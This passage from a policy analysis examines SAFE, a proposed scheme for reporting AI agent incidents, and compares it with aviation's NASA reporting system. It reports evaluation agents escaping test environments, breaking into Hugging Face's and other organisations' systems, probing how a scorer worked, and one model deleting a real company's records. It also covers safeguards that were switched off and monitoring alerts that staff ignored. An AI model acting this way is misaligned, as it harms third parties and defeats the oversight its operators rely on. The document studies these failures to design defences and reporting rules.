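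OpenAI's technical report would have missed the 30-day deadline in every row, by 7 to 16 days. Whether OpenAI would have met the earlier deadlines depends more on when the clock starts. If it started with the break-in, the confidential report would have been due on 16 July. OpenAI could not have met that deadline, because the alert that led it to discover what had happened came three days later.

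The date of the event is also debatable. Agents had taken control of a customer's application on another cloud service, Modal, on 9 July. On 26 May, agents in a separate research workload had used exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion, but it would probably count as unauthorised access in its own right under SAFE's reported definitions. A deadline counted from 26 May would have fallen on 1 June.

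Starting the clock at detection seems fairer, but detection would need a definition. If it means any employee seeing an agent on the internet without permission, OpenAI's clock arguably began in late May. If the people responsible for incident response must also understand what they are seeing, it began on 19 or 20 July. The second definition would give the most time to companies whose teams do not talk to each other. Starting the clock only when a company has traced the incident to its own agent would allow even more time and reward slow investigation. OpenAI took only a day to do this, but a company with more to hide could take much longer.

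It may be best if the reporting deadlines ran from when anyone working for the operator has reason to suspect that its AI system has reached a third party. The SAFE draft already uses suspicion this way in its rule on continued probing. Each report could also state when the event happened, when the first alert came, when the company identified its own agent and when it warned those affected. A company that ignored alerts for six weeks and then met every deadline would still have to disclose the delay.

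None of these starting points would have protected Hugging Face, because the agents spread through its systems in less time than the shortest fixed deadline allows. The later reports are for companies that might be attacked next.

### An operator outside the scheme

OpenAI would have had no obligations under SAFE in July even if the scheme had existed, because the duty to report falls on the operator and OpenAI was outside the alliance. Anthropic was also outside it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Hugging Face did not know who the operator was, so it could not have checked whether the operator was a member.

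A voluntary report from the victim might have helped more than any of the deadlines. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face's evidence already included the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers and the outside account that the agents had used for storage. If Hugging Face had been able to pass such traces to SAFE on 16 July, and SAFE had circulated them, OpenAI could have searched its own records for them that week. This would be ordinary threat intelligence, used to find a careless operator rather than a criminal. It would also work with operators that had never joined, if they looked at what SAFE sent out.

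OpenAI published its role within a day of discovering it, although no scheme required it to do so. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

Deadlines also have no effect until the operator notices an incident. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing its logs only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and in response to that incident. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had searched the records of 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

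In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the connection open. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

Anthropic published its first account soon after the discovery on Friday 24 July, on the day a confidential report to SAFE would have been due. Counted from the first intrusion, the account was about three months late. A stricter deadline would have made no difference, because nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to report. The company looked because OpenAI had made a public statement. This supports the alliance's belief that firms can learn from each other's incidents, but it is weaker support for confidential reports. If OpenAI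 had told only SAFE, Anthropic's search would have depended on SAFE promptly passing on a warning.

The first search was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to pick out relevant transcripts missed a set of them. Anthropic later reported that its staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass marked 9.2 million of them for closer review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious.

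Published accounts of the draft don't mention a duty to search for past incidents. A yearly search of old records would be a reasonable addition, but it would conflict with short storage periods. Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.

Better monitoring would shorten the wait. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to check its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it is judging its own product with hindsight. Alerts also need a rule about when to stop a run, because OpenAI's responders received the alert of 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI is now working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if paged staff do not respond.

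### What a company can know after 30 days

The first accounts of these incidents got some important things wrong. In July both Hugging Face and OpenAI described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded in August that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. On 15 August, the day of the 30-day deadline, METR's investigators were beginning their third visit to OpenAI to obtain a fuller set of transcripts. Until that visit, they had thought that a recurring name in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project. It actually referred to an agent, usually the one coordinating much of the work.

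Anthropic also had to revise its account. On 30 July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and it admitted that it should not have made "such strong claims" about their beliefs. The later assessment also reports that one model had deleted a real company's records, which the first account did not mention. The company would have needed to know about the deletion long before anyone had settled what the model believed.

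According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. The draft's 30-day report would work best as a narrow account of which systems the agent entered, what it copied or changed, and which safeguards were switched off. The member could explain why the agent did it later, because a member that has to publish an explanation by day 30 may publish the one that suits it best. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes the company made in the month after its disclosure, and shows that a company can start on fixes before it has established why its agent misbehaved.

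## How a report becomes shared guidance

After a member files a confidential report, SAFE would review the incident, compare it with others and publish advice on preventing a repeat. The Linux Foundation has described this work as principles rather than a procedure, so the order of the steps is clearer than how each would be carried out.

| Step | Who acts | What they start with | What they produce | What remains undefined |
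|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential intake | SAFE | A member's first report | A case to investigate | Who works for SAFE, where it stores reports and who may read them |
| Notice | The member, and possibly SAFE | A list of the systems the agent reached | Warnings to affected organisations | Whether SAFE may warn an organisation that the member has not warned |
| Joint review | Participants in SAFE | The report and its evidence | An account of which safeguards failed | Who takes part, and whether they can demand more evidence |
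| Search for repeated failures | SAFE | Accounts of many incidents | A list of recurring control failures | How many incidents make a pattern |
| Recommendation | SAFE | A recurring failure | Guidance that companies can apply and verify | Who approves a finding, and what happens when reviewers disagree |
| Publication | SAFE | Approved guidance | Entries in a shared catalogue | What SAFE withholds, for how long and on whose decision |

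An invented example shows what these steps might involve. Suppose three members report the following incidents within two months:

- An insurer's agent finishes arranging car repairs on a Friday. Its login token (a temporary substitute for a password) for a garage's booking system stays valid for 30 days. On Monday another of the insurer's agents finds the token and opens the garage's customer list.
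- A software firm's coding agent crashes before its harness can delete a password for a client's code. After a restart, the agent picks up an old instruction and changes the client's program.
- A travel agency cancels an agent's booking job, but part of the agent keeps running. Two weeks later it tries to log in to a hotel chain, and fails only because the chain has just replaced its login system.

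### Intake and warnings

According to TinyFish, the insurer's report would go to the alliance rather than an independent body. Its readers might therefore work for the insurer's suppliers or competitors, which makes the lack of rules on access more serious.

De-identification would not solve this at the start, because reviewers will have questions for the insurer and need to know that the three reports came from different companies. SAFE could have a small intake staff keep the names and pass on numbered reports, but nothing public shows that the drafters plan this.

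It is also unclear who would warn the garage. Axios describes this as the member's duty, while SiliconANGLE reports that the alliance would notify the affected parties. Both may be right if SAFE gives the warning only when the member has failed to. SAFE would then have to disclose part of a confidential report, perhaps against the member's wishes, so the draft needs a rule for such disclosures.

Other businesses may use the same harness as the software firm and be at risk, even if the incident hasn't affected them yet. The Linux Foundation and NVIDIA mention notifying only those an incident has affected, so these businesses might hear nothing until SAFE publishes guidance, unless the harness's maker issues its own advisory.

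### The review across seven layers

The Linux Foundation lists seven layers that a review would cover. The table applies them to the three incidents.

| Layer | What reviewers might ask | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Did the model misread its task or ignore a limit? | The insurer's second agent used a token that nobody had given it |
| Safeguards | What should have stopped the agent? | No control checked whether a credential's task had ended |
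| Tools | What could the agent's tools do? | The login tools accepted any stored credential |
| Runtime environments | Where did the agent run, and what could it reach? | The insurer's two agents shared a folder |
| Monitoring | Who would have noticed? | No alert compared logins with finished tasks |
| Human operations | What did staff decide or overlook? | The travel agency assumed that cancelling a job also cancelled its access |
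| Supply chain dependencies | Which outside products or services played a part? | The garage's software issued only 30-day tokens |

This list has no separate layer for instructions or harnesses. A badly written prompt could belong under models or human operations, and a harness fault under tools or runtime environments. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page has a different list of seven layers, which describes how to build an agent system and leaves out staff and suppliers. SAFE will need a firm rule on where to record harness faults, or reviewers may file the same fault in different places and not notice that it recurs.

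Chris Wright, Red Hat's chief technology officer, argues that problems in harnesses, sandboxes and ordinary application layers are software engineering problems, not problems with the model. Red Hat sells enterprise software, so it has a business interest in this view, but the invented cases support it. The insurer's token, for example, would have worked for anyone who found it.

The review will depend on how much members are willing to share. Parnes of Mitiga says disclosure regimes, such as the US securities regulator's four-day rule, encourage companies to share the minimum. He thinks SAFE can work only as a learning regime instead, and expects engineers, not lawyers, to shape its discussions. His expectation seems optimistic for the early stages, because SAFE has its own four-day deadline and calls for a public report within 30 days. Lawyers will probably read both documents before the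 company sends them out. Engineers may have more freedom in the review that follows, if SAFE keeps it separate from the public report.

Reviewers may also need evidence that a member has not offered. GovAI notes that the limited, voluntary investigations of this year's incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. SAFE's reviews would have the same weakness if members alone decided what to hand over.

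### Finding the common failure

The three incidents had different consequences: one exposed a customer list, another altered a program, and the travel agency's did no harm. Reviewers see the similarity only when they compare the safeguards. In each case, the company relied on the harness to clean up after the agent, and nothing outside the harness cut off the credential when the task ended.

Research on reporting rules supports grouping incidents by cause. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and applied them to ten cases. One criterion groups incidents that have the same root cause and occur within a set period. Without it, the framework would have missed two cases, sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, in which each event alone looked too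 minor to count. The test was a paper exercise, and other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

Gomez and colleagues also explain why SAFE may find this difficult. Matching incidents across companies requires agreed definitions and data from several developers, and the number of recorded AI incidents is still small. They cite the European Union's rules for financial firms, which require a firm to combine related IT incidents with the same root cause. But a firm following those rules compares its own records, while SAFE would compare records from companies with different harnesses and logs.

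Borrowing cases from elsewhere would not be easy either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* compares twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and finds that their scope, categories and number of fields vary widely.

However, SAFE might not need many cases to produce useful guidance. Configuration errors in test set-ups led to Anthropic's incidents and the one involving Meta's model, and those few cases are enough to justify requiring a configuration check before each test. That check would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke out of their test environment, so a reviewer who grouped all of these incidents as "escapes from testing" would have more cases but make a worse recommendation.

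### From a failure to a control that others can check

For the three invented incidents, SAFE could recommend that a service outside the harness issue a separate credential for each task. The credential would last 15 minutes, and the service would renew it only while the task was running. If the harness crashed or failed to clean up, the access would still expire soon.

The Linux Foundation names five kinds of material that SAFE could publish "where appropriate". Members of the alliance already have tools for producing some of them, which NVIDIA describes. In this example, the five might be:

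- **A reusable test.** The tester starts a task and ends it in three ways: by letting it finish, by cancelling it and by crashing the harness. After 16 minutes the tester tries the credential, which must fail each time. Microsoft's RAMPART turns real incidents into tests like this, which run again whenever the software changes.
- **A machine-readable policy.** This is a rule that software can enforce directly, such as "refuse any request whose task is no longer running". Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing such rules.
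- **A detection rule.** Monitoring software raises an alert when anyone uses a credential after its task has ended.
- **A reference configuration.** This is a set of recommended settings, here with the 15-minute limit and separate storage for each agent.
- **Incident response guidance.** The company cancels the credential, lists every login since the task ended and warns the owners of those systems.

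Suppose a bank with no incident of its own reads the guidance. It runs the test on its six types of agent, and five pass. The sixth fails because its payment supplier issues only yearly keys. The bank moves the key to a gateway that connects on the agent's behalf only until the task ends, and the agent passes. The bank also applies the detection rule to its last 90 days of logs and finds four late logins, including one to the supplier's system. If the bank is a member of SAFE, it may have an incident to report.

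The bank could show its auditors the test results and the settings. Red Hat's asago project would help, since it links each clause of a written policy to the control that enforces it. The Linux Foundation wants guidance that organisations can "implement and verify", but there is no sign that SAFE would inspect anyone's results. The bank would judge its own compliance unless a customer or auditor repeated the test.

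### Keeping up with changing agents

Even this simple control could become outdated. According to NVIDIA, the software company LangChain is adding features that let an agent resume interrupted work from a saved state. An agent that pauses for a week has not finished, crashed or been cancelled, so the test above would not cover it. A harness that counted the pause as running time would renew the credential all week. SAFE would have to add pausing to the test and recommend issuing a new credential when work resumes.

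Guidance about a model's behaviour will probably become outdated sooner, and it is harder to test because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. If an agent misuses a leftover password in one run out of 200, a test of 100 runs has about a 61% chance of missing the fault. A tester would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and would have to start again with the next model. The credential test does not depend on what the model does, so SAFE would do well to prefer controls outside the model wherever they can solve the problem.

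Somebody also has to maintain the catalogue. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asked how anyone would validate the alliance's work when outsiders contribute to open-source projects and volunteers largely run them. He suggested that code signing may help, SiliconANGLE reports. A signature can show who published a detection rule and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the rule works. SAFE could address this by listing a named maintainer for each entry, the software versions that person tested and the next review date.

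### Confidential reports and public lessons

Some details in a report would help attackers. SAFE should never publish working credentials, and it should hold back the steps for exploiting a software flaw until the supplier has fixed it. Prompts that reliably make an agent ignore its limits are harder to handle, because there may be no complete fix to wait for. Since a test that contains such a prompt is useful to both defenders and attackers, SAFE might share the test only with companies that run the affected system, and publish the control that limits the damage.

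An attacker gains little from reading that access should expire, so the credential guidance poses no such problem. The same will be true of many lessons about missing safeguards, which weakens the case for sharing SAFE's findings only with its members.

It is unclear how much the drafters intend to publish. *What Is SAFE?*, an explainer from the security company Secure.com, describes the plan as private at first, with lessons published later. Accascina, writing on CircleID, understood only that SAFE may eventually publish some findings, subject to safety considerations. The Linux Foundation's wording, "could publish", is closer to Accascina's reading.

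Accascina wants a firmer default, with reports confidential and lessons public. He thinks any exceptions should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. He worries that companies will treat damage to their reputation as a danger to the public. He also argues that people outside the membership will keep building AI systems and repeating mistakes that members already understand, which will eventually expose members too.

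His proposal limits the power of the organisation involved in an incident. That organisation could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but it would not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. In the invented case, the insurer could correct the token's lifetime from 60 days to 30, or ask for a delay because the garage had not yet cancelled the token. It could not block the lesson on the grounds that customers might be alarmed. The same limit should apply to the garage, which might prefer that nobody learn about its 30-day tokens. Without this rule, the most embarrassing failures would be the most likely to be left out of the catalogue. The Linux Foundation says no single vendor should control SAFE's findings, and giving each member a veto would undermine that promise. But the foundation has not explained who would decide a dispute over publication.

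The best argument against a strong default of openness is that members may report less. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear exposure, and that mixing it with incident reporting can damage the cooperation it depends on. SAFE mixes them, because the same incident may lead to both a confidential review and a public report by the member. Once the insurer has published its account, readers could easily recognise the company in SAFE's anonymous version. Confidentiality would therefore protect near misses and smaller incidents much better than serious ones.

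Combining several reports into one lesson makes each company harder to identify. A rule about expiring credentials, for example, need not mention garages or insurers. But SAFE would have to wait for similar cases while other companies remained exposed. After a serious incident, SAFE should publish the control immediately, even if readers can guess which company reported the incident.

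## Who takes part and who controls it

Whoever runs SAFE would decide whom to warn and what to publish. SAFE has no known members yet, so the Open Secure AI Alliance is the best indication of who might run it.

### Drafters, members and reporters

The figure of more than 120 organisations in news reports is the number of alliance members, not the number of companies that wrote the draft or have promised to report incidents under it. Possibly no company has made that promise.

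Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Other members contributed, but published accounts do not name them. Red Hat says the Linux Foundation, which is now collecting comments on the draft, also helped develop it.

The Linux Foundation named 37 partners, including itself and Nvidia, when the alliance launched on 27 July. By 4 August, Nvidia put the number at more than 120. The SAFE draft came out that same day, so most of these organisations probably joined without having seen it, and their membership is poor evidence that they support it. The alliance's website invites members to contribute tools, models or research, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers, but it does not mention a duty to report incidents.

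No company is known to have publicly committed to reporting under SAFE, including the five that led the drafting. The closest any has come is a comment from Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia and its deputy head of information security, who told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people "want to share", without naming anyone. Companies have a fair reason to wait, since the wording may change and there is nowhere to send a report. But Nvidia or Cisco could already promise to join if the final text keeps the main duties, and that would be better evidence of SAFE's prospects than the size of the alliance.

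### The alliance's members

Nvidia's enlarged list has 122 names, and no later count has appeared. At least 25 are mainly security companies, such as Palo Alto Networks, Okta and Zscaler. The Linux Foundation's launch list had only three security companies. Many others on Nvidia's list make business software or store and process data, including Adobe, SAP, Salesforce and Snowflake. The rest include cloud providers (Amazon and Microsoft), chip and computer makers (Intel and Dell), telecoms companies (NTT and SK Telecom), firms that build agents or the tools for running them (Cognition and LangChain) and AI model developers (Mistral and Cohere). Very few, such as the bank Capital One, mainly buy technology.

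The 122 names represent fewer independent organisations than that, because IBM owns Red Hat and Microsoft owns GitHub.

The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 announced on 27 July, the day of the launch, that it would join, according to The National (2026). G42 was not on the Linux Foundation's list that day but is on Nvidia's longer one. Nvidia calls everyone on its list an "inaugural partner", so the label doesn't show who was there at the start.

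### Who could join SAFE

SAFE's membership could be broader than the alliance's. Virtualization & Cloud Review lists most of the types of participant in the draft, which reportedly also includes civil society. The table compares these types with Nvidia's list.

| Class in the draft | Alliance members that might fit | Notable gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Mistral, Cohere, Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
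| AI deployers | Uber, DoorDash | Small businesses |
| Evaluation, hosting, cloud and tool providers | Amazon, Hugging Face, LangChain | Independent evaluators such as METR |
| Enterprise customers | Capital One, Visa | Hospitals, insurers |
| Independent security researchers | None, since the list has only organisations | Individuals who look for flaws |
| Critical-infrastructure operators | NTT, SK Telecom | Power and water companies |
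| Government and standards organisations | The Linux Foundation, which supports work on standards | Governments, ISO |
| Civil society | Mozilla, arguably | Consumer and privacy groups |

Writing on CircleID, Accascina reports that the draft admits governments and standards bodies only as "non-controlling observers". They could presumably attend and comment but not decide. Published accounts do not specify the rights of the other classes of participants or whether observers could read confidential reports. A company might hesitate to report an incident if its regulator were an observer.

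Some companies would fit several classes. Microsoft, for example, develops models, uses them in its own products, provides cloud computing and sells security software. If each class chose its own representatives, Microsoft could help choose them for four classes, and a hospital for only one or two. Organisations harmed by someone else's agent have no separate class, although they depend most on SAFE's warnings.

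### The absent AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent from the alliance's launch. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* describes them as the three labs most identified with advanced closed models, which companies offer as a service without releasing the model itself. None of the three is on Nvidia's list of 122. The Stack reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside the alliance when it moved to the Linux Foundation in September, and there is no sign that any of the three has joined since. Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, is a member.

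Anthropic is the only absent company whose reason for not joining has been reported. According to The Stack, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided against joining because he was concerned about people weaponising open-weight models, which anyone can download. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) adds that he rejected the claim that such models necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders over attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He said this before SAFE appeared, so he was objecting to an alliance that promotes open models, not to a scheme for reporting incidents.

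The absence of OpenAI and Google is harder to explain. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, found no clear reason for it at the launch, and neither company seems to have given one since. Both eventually signed a separate open letter supporting open-weight models, which Anthropic did not sign, so they probably do not share Amodei's objection. The Next Web concludes that OpenAI will sign a letter about open weights but will not join an organisation that ships open tools, though that may read too much into OpenAI's silence. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all work with Nvidia in Akrites, a Linux Foundation project for fixing flaws in open-source software, so the Foundation's role as host is unlikely to explain their absence from the alliance.

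Meta signed the open letter too but is not on Nvidia's list. Z.ai, the Chinese lab whose model Hugging Face used to analyse the July intrusion, is not on it either. The Next Web writes that the alliance, which heavily emphasised that episode, had not invited the lab.

These gaps matter because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, which built the models or agents in the best-known incidents, do not belong to the alliance. SAFE could still receive reports of incidents with their models, since a member that ran an agent on a closed model would be the operator and would have to report. But it would miss incidents in the developers' own tests, and its reviewers could not require the developer to help them find out why a model had behaved as it did.

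Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers "need to be at the table". He also wants agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope, which might make it easier to persuade the developers to take part.

### Who controls the alliance

In a July research note, the Cloud Security Alliance criticised the Open Secure AI Alliance for having no charter and no board. A charter would set out who can make which decisions, and a board would give members and outsiders someone to hold responsible. At the time, Nvidia published the list of members and invited other organisations to express interest in joining.

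The move to the Linux Foundation in September dealt with part of this criticism. New members now enrol through the Foundation, and the alliance's website carries the Foundation's copyright notice and links to its policies. However, neither the website nor Virtualization & Cloud Review's account of the move describes a charter, a board, membership fees or voting rules. These may exist, but an outsider could not tell from the website who would settle a disagreement between Nvidia and another member.

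How much influence Nvidia keeps would depend on the details of the governance. Many Linux Foundation projects have a governing board, on which the members that pay most each appoint a representative, and a technical committee of active contributors. Nvidia would have one vote among several on such a board. But this arrangement favours companies that can afford a seat, and the company that assigns the most engineers to the work can end up controlling the technical committee.

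Nvidia's share of the alliance may also soon grow. On 3 September, one day after the Foundation announced the move, Nvidia said it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). If the purchase goes through, two of the five companies that led the drafting will have the same owner. Hugging Face also has the best-documented experience among the drafters as a victim of other parties' agents, and it would no longer speak for victims independently. A charter could limit the effect by giving companies under common ownership a single vote.

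### Who would control the findings

Control of SAFE is somewhat separate from control of the alliance. The Linux Foundation reports that the draft calls for "independent governance" with representatives from across the AI ecosystem, and recommends that no single vendor or industry segment control SAFE's findings. The Foundation does not explain in its announcement how SAFE would choose the representatives or how anyone would enforce the limit on control.

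Giving each company one vote, for instance, would be a fairly easy way to stop one vendor from controlling the findings. Control by a single industry segment is a bigger problem. Well over 100 of the alliance's 122 members sell technology, so under that rule they could outvote the members that mainly use it by about ten to one.

Suppose an agent gets out of a test network because a cloud provider's default setting left a connection open. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review, SAFE's reviewers would ask whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner had "invalidated assumed controls", which fits this case well. The provider would prefer a finding that its customer should have changed the setting. A security company that sells monitoring might recommend more of it. The cheapest fix is for the provider to ship a safer default. Customers are the most likely to argue for that, but they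 would have the fewest votes.

SAFE could reduce this problem by barring reviewers from cases that involve their employer's products or those of a close competitor. It could also reserve half the votes on findings for organisations that use AI systems but do not sell them. Both rules would slow reviews, and the second would require SAFE to recruit many more such organisations than the alliance has attracted so far.

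### Open models and equal treatment

SAFE is supposed to treat open and proprietary AI alike, but the alliance that proposed it favors open models. Its website describes them as "foundational to secure AI". In its launch statement, Nvidia accepts that the world needs both kinds but asks policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets. The Foundation is neutral between vendors but also favors open models. It signed the open letter on open-weight models and wants policymakers to encourage them.

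This could affect which findings SAFE is willing to publish. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 told Muncaster that once a model runs in isolation, its safety controls are "just another layer of software" that people can modify or remove. A company might download an open model and remove its safeguards to make it a better security tester. If the model then attacked a stranger's server, a fair review might conclude that the safeguards were too easy to remove. That finding would help anyone who wants to restrict open models. The alliance campaigns against blanket restrictions, so it would be more convenient for it to blame the company that removed the safeguards.

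The drafters already use incidents to argue for open models. Red Hat emphasises that proprietary models caused July's intrusion and that open ones were critical to resolving it. Both points are true, but OpenAI's own account describes disabled safeguards and an alert that its responders did not act on, and either could happen with an open model. A SAFE review of the same incident would be useful only if it concentrated on those failures.

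SAFE may collect uneven evidence about open and closed models even if it applies the same rules to both. A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can often see what customers' agents are doing, and it can change the model for everybody at once. The developer of an open model can do neither once people have downloaded it. The Linux Foundation acknowledges that no single developer controls released weights and that modified versions can be difficult to trace. SAFE might therefore receive many reports about a few closed models and scattered reports about hundreds of variants of open ones, even if both failed equally often. Comparing the totals to judge which kind is safer would be misleading.

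It is unclear from published accounts of the draft whether companies could join SAFE without joining the alliance or endorsing its views. Allowing this would help because it would remove the only objection Anthropic is known to have raised. SAFE could then leave campaigning to the alliance.

### International legitimacy

Most of the alliance's members are American. Nvidia's list also includes European, Canadian, Israeli, Indian, Japanese and South Korean companies, as well as G42 and China's Lenovo, but none of the listed members appears to have its headquarters in Africa or Latin America.

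Accascina, the former UN official, thinks SAFE should address this before it starts. He points out that no international public institution appears in the draft, although a successful SAFE would shape how the world defines, classifies and investigates AI incidents. He regards these as governance functions, whatever the drafters call them. He argues that a scheme designed by organisations close to the leading AI markets will reflect their concerns and vocabulary, even if nobody intends it to.

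Accascina's main precedent is the internet's system of names and addresses. In 1998 the US government published a policy paper, to which he contributed, and the process that followed produced ICANN, a body led by the private sector that coordinates the system. Accascina thinks the mistake was to assume that international participation and accountability would be easy to add later, not to choose private leadership. By his account, ICANN's legitimacy did not catch up with its function until 2016, when the US government gave up its remaining oversight role.

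He proposes a modest role for international institutions, with no veto and no access to confidential reports. They would help design the incident categories, data formats and tests, and would distribute anonymised lessons to countries that the founding companies do not reach. His suggestions include the OECD, the UN's new scientific panel on AI and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. He also criticises his own side, saying these institutions should stop making summit speeches and formally ask SAFE for access to its combined findings, offering help with formats and distribution in return.

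The main arguments for leaving the work to industry are speed and technical knowledge, and Accascina accepts much of this case. The alliance produced a draft little more than a week after its launch, while the ISO/IEC standard for reporting AI incidents is not due until late 2027. If companies had to wait for governments to agree on definitions, the agents might be several generations out of date by then. The companies that run agents also know which records exist and which controls are practical.

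John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many of the new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments step in with laws. It is reasonable to suspect the alliance of this, since it offers its members a chance to shape guidance for regulators. The draft has also made no visible progress since August, so the alliance's speed is less impressive than it looked then.

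SAFE needs less international approval to begin work than ICANN did, because a country that disliked SAFE's categories could use the OECD's, whereas everyone who wants an ordinary web address depends on the one system that ICANN coordinates. But categories are hard to change once companies have built software around them and have years of records to compare. Giving outside institutions a say in the categories now, while leaving individual cases to SAFE's reviewers, would take the alliance little time. The OECD already has a reporting format and could propose changes to SAFE's through the public consultation, without waiting for the alliance to create a role for it.

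## Reasons to report, compared with aviation's system

A company that reports an AI incident may face lawsuits, lost customers and questions from regulators, while the lesson mainly helps other companies that have not yet had the same failure. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries and found that people and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. SAFE aims to overcome this reluctance with a model from aviation, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots have reported their own mistakes for 50 years.

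### When silence pays

Suppose a company finds out that its agent has logged in to a supplier's system, and nobody outside the company has noticed. Reporting this would cost the company $2 million in legal fees, claims and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that somebody finds out anyway, and the concealment would then raise the cost to $5 million. Silence therefore has an expected cost of $1 million, half the cost of reporting. But a report would let 30 other companies fix the same weakness and avoid losses of $200,000 each, or $6 million in total.

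Any one of three changes would make reporting cheaper than silence:

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $2 million | $1 million | Silence, by $1 million |
| Legal protection removes $1.2 million of the cost | $0.8 million | $1 million | Reporting, by $0.2 million |
| A company that stays silent loses access to other members' findings, worth $1.2 million to it | $2 million | $2.2 million | Reporting, by $0.2 million |
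| The chance of discovery rises to 50% | $2 million | $2.5 million | Reporting, by $0.5 million |

Reciprocal access to other companies' findings, the third row, is a good reason to join SAFE but a weak reason to report any particular incident. SAFE could not shut out a member for hiding an incident that SAFE did not know about, so a member could report a few harmless near misses, hide a break-in and keep its access.

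SAFE members would also have to warn the supplier. Once a company had done that, the incident would no longer be secret, so telling SAFE as well might do the company little further harm. The hard decision is whether to warn the supplier at all. Reporting a near miss usually does a company less harm, but outsiders hardly ever discover near misses, so the company risks almost nothing by staying silent.

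### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

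The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in its first six months, according to Linda Connell, a former director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by the pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union had told the FAA that it could not receive the reports itself, because it also punishes pilots who break its rules. The FAA then turned to NASA, which researches aviation but does not regulate it. NASA has run ASRS since 15 April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

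*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an even earlier attempt. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA collected reports of near misses between aircraft and promised immunity to those who filed them. It withdrew the promise after about a year, the number of reports fell sharply, and the FAA abandoned the scheme. Eisenbraun also cites a roughly tenfold rise in reports when NASA took over in 1976, which doesn't quite fit Connell's account of no reports at all, but in both accounts the regulator's own programme failed. The FAA's offer to waive penalties seems to date from 1975, so immunity alone was probably not enough while the regulator received the reports. But NASA's arrival coincided with stronger promises of anonymity and with support from pilots' and controllers' organisations, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

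### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. They file as individuals, not for their companies. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that governs the scheme, describe the main steps:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form, usually online. The top of the form, called the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.
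2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. Two analysts read every other report within five working days. If they see an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can deal with it.
4. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
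5. NASA returns the identification strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It deletes other identifying details and destroys the original report.
6. Selected reports go into a public database. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, and research on recurring problems.

NASA does not let its analysts hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline, to avoid conflicts of interest. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

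### The ten-day rule and its exclusions

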